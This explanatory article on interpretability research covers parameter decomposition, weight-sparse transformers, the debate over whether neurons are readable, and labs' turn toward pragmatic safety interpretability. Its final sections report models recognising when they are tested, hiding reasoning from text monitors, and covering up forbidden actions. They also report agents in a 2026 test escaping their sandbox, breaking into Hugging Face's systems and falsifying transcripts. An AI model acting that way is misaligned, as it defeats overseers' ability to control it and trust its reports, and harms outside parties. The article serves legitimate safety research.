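Models improve slowly late in training, so even the small difference between these losses can represent most of the training. A reader who studies only the 205 pieces marked as needed for a token is studying something closer to a model stopped an eighth of the way through training. The search for damaging combinations gave worse results. The KL divergence between the new output and the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25, an enormous difference, after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every such attack, but the results show that the pieces marked as unneeded can greatly change the output in the wrong combination.

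Compared with transcoders, the method needed fewer active parts for the same accuracy when each method had its usual training objective, but it had no clear advantage when the objectives matched. Its parts were about as interpretable as transcoder features and split less. A few parts still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, so the problem of polysemantic neurons can return at this level.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) choose between decompositions differently, by requiring each piece of a matrix to correspond to learned features in the activations it uses or produces. This allowed them to decompose weights in Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied. However, the pieces may inherit problems from the features they depend on, such as the tendency to split.

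### Training with mostly zero weights

A developer can also train a network to have readable parts from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one feature over many neurons.

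They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when every part outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. A circuit is a set of neurons and other small parts, with the connections between them. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

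The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. One neuron becomes active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark, and copies the value of the second neuron from there. The copied value determines which mark the model predicts.

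The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could check them all, including the 32 that the task doesn't use.

Another circuit predicts whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the tokens so far, and predicts two if the average exceeds a threshold. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after 10 tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. After 40 tokens the average is 0.05, and the model incorrectly predicts one. The real model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers had not taken apart. Reading the parts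 revealed an error that nobody had been looking for, whereas in the apartment experiments, people who saw a model's weights were no better at noticing its errors.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model. This is about as close as a language model has come to meeting Lipton's definition of decomposability, which requires an explanation for every parameter.

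But interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose those circuits because they looked simple. The models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models will probably never match the most capable ones. They therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, so that people can study the sparse model instead of the ordinary one. They describe the results as preliminary.

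### Were the neurons readable all along?

All these methods assume that an ordinary network's neurons are a poor place to start. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the cat-and-car neuron, argued that this assumption was mostly wrong. He looked again at the images that activate the neuron and saw that it detects a V shape. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

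Cammarata attributes most polysemantic neurons to a process he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron branches out from its original meaning into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The meanings look unrelated only to someone who doesn't know the steps between them. The late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret, which he blames on flaws in its design. In a better-designed model of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

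For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can have different meanings. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, points out that the two figures measure different things. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. That is a fairer comparison, but the result still depends, as he acknowledges, on what counts as one meaning, since an imaginative person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples.

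A better test of a description is whether it predicts how the neuron will behave. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so the researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which the researchers argue matter most. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

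That last figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 3% of those were unexplained, that would leave more than 8,000 unexplained neurons on every token. A model can therefore have too many parts to follow even when almost all of them are readable.

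Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explain how a neuron can respond to unrelated topics and still have a clear function. One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is active for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the answer "John" more likely. Anyone who looks only at what activates the neuron will miss this. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output, they found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

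These results weaken the case that superposition is the main reason neurons are hard to interpret, but they don't rule it out. A network could still store some learned features as combinations of many neurons, each of which also has an interpretable function of its own.

### Complete or partial understanding

Cammarata hopes people will be able to understand entire networks. He compares this to solving a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where every solved part narrows down the parts around it. If the comparison holds, explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts of interest. Deception, for example, may arise from many small mechanisms that nobody would know to look for without understanding the rest of the network. He calls the claim that this approach may be most of what people need "highly speculative". Work on parameter decomposition and sparse training has a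 similar aim, but its best results come from models far smaller than those in everyday use.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that a map of the parts would be enough. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, even if people can make sense of some of what a neuron does. A neuron for pointed objects could, in principle, be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This is again the problem of interactions, because a label based on what a neuron does in most texts is little help in predicting what it does in a rare combination. A network with 286,000 active neurons has about 41 billion pairs of them, and even more groups of three. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda also objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with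 one meaning is too loose.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. One of their reasons, which Henry (2026) quotes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models acting over many steps in complex environments, which is much more complicated than a circuit closing quotation marks.

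Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test. To check for this, researchers can look for a direction in the activations that represents being tested, suppress it and see whether the behaviour gets worse. They need to understand only one learned feature of the network to do this.

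Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long pursued complete decomposition, has moved the same way. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. These reasons concern urgency and don't imply that complete decomposition is impossible.

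In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, the outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the activations of the main model involved, and the investigators could not run it afterwards. Even a rough detector of a few learned features would have given them evidence other than the agents' own words.

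The two approaches can share the same parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons for practical tasks without trying to explain the rest of the network. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that others had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how it was hidden.
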